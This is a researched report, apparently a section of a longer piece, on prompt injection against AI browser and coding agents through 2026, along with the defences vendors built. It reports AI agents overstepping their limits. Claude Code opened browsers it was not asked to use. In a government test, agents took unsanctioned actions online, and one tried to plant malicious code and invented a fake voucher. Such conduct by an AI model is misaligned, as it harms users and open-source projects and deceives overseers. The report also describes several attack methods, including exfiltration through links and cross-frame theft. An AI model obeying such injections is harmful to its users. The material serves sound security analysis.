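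Before the launch, OpenAI had tested Atlas with red teams, trained the model with rewards for ignoring malicious instructions, and added overlapping guardrails and new detection systems. Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" on which adversaries would spend significant time and resources. Willison was glad to see OpenAI admit this, but he saw such determined adversaries as a reason not to rely on guardrails. He was also wary of "defense in depth", or several layers of protection, because it can make people feel safer than they are even though it makes attacks harder.

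Willison was more enthusiastic about rapid response. OpenAI planned to identify attack campaigns quickly and block them, and it can watch for new patterns across its whole user base because all the traffic passes through its systems. Willison wrote that the first victims would still suffer, but a successful attack should not work for long. Security researcher Michael Bargury disagreed in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a commentary on both Stuckey and Willison. He argued that attackers now automatically generate an endless supply of working prompts, so blocking another one is "a PR strategy". The two have different attackers in mind: rapid response should help against someone who posts the same attack in a thousand places, but do very little against someone who writes a new one for a single target.

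Willison also praised logged-out mode, in which the agent runs without the user's existing cookies and isn't signed in to any account unless the user specifically approves it. He called it "very smart" and already had his own coding agents open websites in a browser with none of his sessions. A hijacked agent in this mode may still do something foolish, but it can't read the user's email unless it is signed in to that account. Bargury liked the mode too but doubted that people would choose it with logged-in mode "right there".

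Stuckey recommended logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". Filling a shopping cart was generally safer than telling the agent to review the user's emails and take whatever action they needed. Limiting the agent to narrow tasks is sensible, but limiting it to trusted sites is harder, because a site can be trustworthy while much of its text comes from strangers. Rehberger had planted his attack against Operator on GitHub, and Brave had used Reddit. Users would have to consider who could have written each part of a page, which few people do. Willison called logged-in mode "scary" because it left such decisions to the user, which he considered an unfair burden on almost anyone.

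Watch mode requires the user to keep the page in view while the agent works on a sensitive site. Willison thought this sounded reasonable in theory and compared it to a driver-assistance system that makes drivers keep their hands on the wheel. He then briefly tried Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site. Watch mode didn't seem to start on either, and Atlas kept navigating, including on the bank's site, after he switched to another application. Stuckey had promised that the agent would pause when the user left the tab, but Willison had left the application, so the tab may still have counted as active even though he was no longer looking at it.

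Watch mode was new to Willison, but OpenAI's Operator system card had described it in January. It paused the agent on certain sites when the user became inactive or moved to another page. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* gave email and financial services as examples. Bargury saw a further weakness if an AI model decides when to start watch mode, since an attacker might mislead that model too. He preferred hard rules, but thought a rule covering all of a site like GitHub would interrupt people so often that they would stop paying attention.

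Stuckey ended by comparing prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits. Willison didn't think the average user ever learned them. He pointed out that the fight against viruses had gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. Stuckey's statement did little to change his view of browser agents, but it persuaded him that OpenAI understood the problem and was investing seriously in addressing it. He expected the next few months to show how well the protections worked.

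### The burden on users

Claude for Chrome and Atlas both left a good deal of security work to their users. A Claude user had to decide which sites to allow and read each confirmation carefully. An Atlas user had to choose between the logged-in and logged-out modes, keep requests narrow and watch the agent. Willison claimed that people would do this badly. He had no measurements to support the claim, but Anthropic later supplied some.

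Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In real use, people approved 97 percent of permission prompts.

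The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and a shell command is harder to judge than "send this email?". Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and that check stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that the confirmations in a browser agent would have to work several times better to be much of a defense. They might, since users of the coding agent rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, so people apparently pay attention when a question is rare and substantial.

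In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the automated check was better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. The study therefore supports his objection to relying on users, but recommends the kind of filter he had also objected to.

### The Agents Rule of Two

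Willison's preferred alternative is to limit what an agent can do, and at the end of October Meta published a rule for deciding on those limits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on the lethal trifecta and on a similarly named rule from Google's Chromium browser project. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

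- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something, for example by deleting an email or placing an order. The third property is therefore broader than its counterpart in the trifecta, and the rule covers the attack in which Claude emptied a mailbox. An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own. Meta would have a person approve the agent's actions or use some other reliable check.

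Meta gives the example of a web research assistant, which reads untrusted pages and sends requests to any address, so Meta would run it in a restricted browser without the user's sessions. Atlas in logged-out mode is close to this design. In logged-in mode Atlas has all three properties, as does Claude for Chrome when it works on someone's mailbox, so both need supervision under the rule. Meta recognizes that a user may approve a warning blindly, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The rule also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opened private files.

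Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, reviewed the rule on 2 November and liked it "a lot", mainly because it covered harms that his trifecta left out. On reflection, he found a flaw in Meta's diagram, which labeled every pair of properties "safe" even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter much to the user. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer resolves the flaw, but a developer now has to decide which systems are sensitive before applying the rule, and for a browser agent that could be almost any site where the user has an account.

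In the same post Willison reviewed *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They found that attackers who adapt to a defense can usually defeat it, even when it had stopped nearly every attack in its designers' own tests. The researchers hoped tougher testing would lead to reliable defenses. Willison didn't expect any soon, and took the result as a strong argument for following Meta's rule in the meantime.

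## Lower attack rates, new flaws and Willison's own use, December 2025 to December 2026

Two months after Atlas launched, Willison solved a real problem with a browser agent for the first time. Files in one directory of his website had a setting that let other sites load them, and he couldn't remember where he had turned it on. He suspected Cloudflare, whose control panel he finds hard to navigate. On 22 December 2025 he installed Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome), signed in to Cloudflare and asked the agent to find the setting. It did so in one minute and 45 seconds. Willison called this "a very positive experience", but he had watched the agent "like a hawk" and remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents in general.

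The agent was working in an account that controls his website, so a hijacking could have been serious. But the panel probably contained little text that a stranger could have written, and the task was short enough to watch from start to finish. Dane Stuckey had recommended logged-in mode for similar narrow tasks on trusted sites.

In February 2026 Willison used Claude in Chrome again, to add percentage labels to a bar chart on a public leaderboard of coding models. Claude drew the labels by adding a script to the page. The task didn't require an account. Claude appears from the transcript to have switched partway through to Playwright, a separate tool for controlling browsers, which Willison didn't think he had set up.

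Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the cause of a stray scrollbar. He stepped away, and when he came back it was opening windows in his regular Firefox, and later in Safari, though he hadn't told it to use a browser. Users can watch a browser agent closely only if they know one is running.

### Harder tests for Claude in Chrome

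Anthropic had published new attack figures in November 2025, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Its automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, then the newest model, succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without the safeguards from the August pilot and 7.6 percent with them. Improved safeguards lowered the rate to 1.4 percent. Anthropic wrote that even 1 percent was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

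Nine months later, the same model did much worse against stronger attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, had an attack success rate of 16.7 percent in a test with attacks from professional red-teamers. The earlier rate of 1.4 percent was for one particular attacker. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the stronger attacks are the obvious explanation for the increase.

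By then Anthropic had newer models and a second layer of defense. Programs called probes scan web content for likely injections before Claude acts on it. A classifier then compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode. It publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Anthropic tested several models for the July 2026 card on 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, used 110 scenarios:

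| Model | Card | Attack success rate without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 0% |

These figures are far better than the 11.2 percent that Willison had called catastrophic. All 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in auto mode failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.27 percent and the attempts were independent, all 1,100 would still fail about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker would need about 255 tries for an even chance of success, compared with six at 11.2 percent.

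But this calculation assumes that future attacks will be like the ones in the test. Anthropic generated the browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on later models, so the attacker never adapted to Fable 5.1. In a separate test of coding agents, described in the same card, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent without probes, and from 0.39 to 18.21 percent with them. Anthropic considers this test much more favorable to the attacker than real life, since the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The test also left out the classifier that checks actions. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's very low rate will last.

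Anthropic's figures also don't apply to other companies' agents. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark, built with British and American government institutes, that covers coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, without its protections specific to prompt injection. The rate was 9.2 percent against the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent against most of the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what companies disclose about their agents, found no published safety evaluation of Comet's agent and no third-party testing.

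### The email challenge

Some evidence also came from outside the companies. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, gave it some secrets and invited the public to extract them by sending it email. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules that forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody extracted a secret. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the account because so much mail was arriving.

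Willison found this surprising when he wrote about it on 26 June 2026. It matched his impression that the labs' training was making attacks much harder to carry out. He still wouldn't recommend putting a system into production where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail too.

### Flaws in the browsers

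In 2026, several research teams studied how far a successful prompt injection can reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents in late January and early February. They put test pages on two domains, displayed one site in a frame on the other, and prompted each agent to find out what it could read and do across the boundary. They found that in four of the seven browsers, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

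The researchers demonstrated the full theft on Atlas in agent mode. The agent copied content from the framed site into a form that sent it to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same attack if an injection succeeded. A sensitive site can block this version by refusing to appear inside other sites' frames, but the attack can also work in reverse, with a hostile advertisement reading the page around it. The study didn't measure how often injections succeed, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's low rates.

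Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned particularly about Claude for Chrome, because an extension can put its own scripts into web pages. Willison had been impressed when Claude did this to his bar chart. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security, largely because their agents could do less.

The vendors had more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because the report didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said, though he thought they might be ready eventually.

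The security firm Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion in January. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft in products it left unnamed because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, and recommended extending the same-origin policy to the agents themselves. Wang and colleagues then built such a restriction into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, and found that the browser stayed useful and ran only slightly slower. But such a deterministic restriction can interfere with legitimate tasks that move information between sites, such as copying an address from an email into a booking form, and someone has to decide which of those to allow.

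In July, Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that attackers could exploit without fooling the model. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the extension started any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that the click came from the user. Another installed extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. Getting an extension onto the victim's browser was a real obstacle for attackers. But training Claude to resist injections wouldn't prevent this attack, because the command came through a channel that the extension trusted.

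### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

OpenAI's diagnosis was by now fairly close to Willison's. In a December 2025 post on hardening Atlas, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explained what that meant for design. The most effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. One example from 2025, an email that looked like an ordinary follow-up about staff changes, worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such messages because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

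OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects customers to sometimes deceive the worker. For ChatGPT, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. If it finds any, it shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request. OpenAI also applied the check to page visits in Atlas. Safe Url only has to recognize the outgoing data, which is usually easier than recognizing the attack.

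Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI began rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. Injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads, and OpenAI warns that they can affect its answers. Willison thought Lockdown Mode looked "really good". It removes the external communication that the lethal trifecta requires, which he considers by far the easiest of the three parts to restrict without making a system much less useful. It relies on fixed rules rather than a second AI model that an attacker could manipulate.

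Willison also inferred that if Lockdown Mode is necessary, ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt at exfiltration. Stuckey said that the mode was meant for people at elevated risk and that it reduced functionality. That loss is especially serious for browser agents. An agent can answer questions about a saved page without contacting anyone, but it has to send something to a restaurant's website to book a table.

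Fixed rules can have holes as well. In July, Willison described one in the tool that ordinary Claude chat uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic allowed the tool to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it put stolen data into a new address. But Anthropic also let it follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, who found the hole, built a site on which Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. Much of the appeal of fixed rules is that a repair like this closes the route for good, whatever wording an attacker uses.

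### Auto mode and sandboxes

Anthropic came to rely more on AI checks. After the study in which only 13.6 percent of testers refused a dangerous command, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most plans in August. That month it also released Claude in Chrome to all paying subscribers, with the same mechanism approving actions it classifies as safe. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. A year earlier, asking users to confirm actions had been one of the extension's main protections.

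Outside evidence for the change came from Trajectory Labs, a firm the company commissioned, which made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running Claude Code in auto mode. None succeeded. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, joked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions look entirely normal.

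Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. Claude Code downloaded an archive and ran code that unexpectedly loaded a hostile file from it. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup. Willison added a correction after a reader pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker. The attack relies on running code on the user's computer, so it doesn't transfer directly to Claude in Chrome. But it shows that an attacker can get past a check on actions by making each action look reasonable.

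Willison agreed with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. He had already said in March that he trusted such limits far more than AI-based protection. A programmer can copy a project into a sandbox with little loss, but an agent that answers someone's email needs access to their mailbox.

### The end of Atlas

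OpenAI ended Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app for longer browsing tasks and to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for help inside Chrome. OpenAI also moved some of the agent's functions into Codex, its coding agent. It presented the move as a way to build a more capable browser experience and gave no security reason for it. The improvements it listed expand what its browser agents can do, and include support for account logins and for downloads, which OpenAI had not allowed Atlas's agent to make.

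### The predicted disaster

Willison had noticed that prompt injection had few real victims despite the demonstrations. In December 2025 he wrote that he had long worried about whether anyone would care about it without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. He was discussing an essay by Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization that ignores safety rules and gets away with it comes to treat this as normal. People have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on it. Rehberger argued that AI companies were likewise mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

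Willison predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security". He meant coding agents, which can run programs on a developer's machine, rather than browser agents in particular. In May he wrote that the disaster still hadn't happened. He said Google's planned assistant Gemini Spark, which connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, could be a top candidate for such a disaster if Google's protections fell short. Google had promised to run each task in a fresh, isolated virtual machine and to keep the user's credentials away from the agent.

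Real attacks happened in the meantime. Researcher Adnan Khan found that the title of a bug report could hijack an AI agent used by Cline, a maker of coding tools, and give an attacker a path to the company's credentials for publishing software. Cline was slow to deal with his report, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered release that installed OpenClaw on users' machines but did nothing worse. Other attackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the bot had been given the power to hand over accounts.

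In July 2026, agents being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, with no outside attacker involved. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for it. Willison was less surprised by the agents' behaviour than by the institute's decision to give them open internet access after disabling the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

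On 8 August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". His posts on prompt injection up to mid-September record no disaster on the scale he had predicted.
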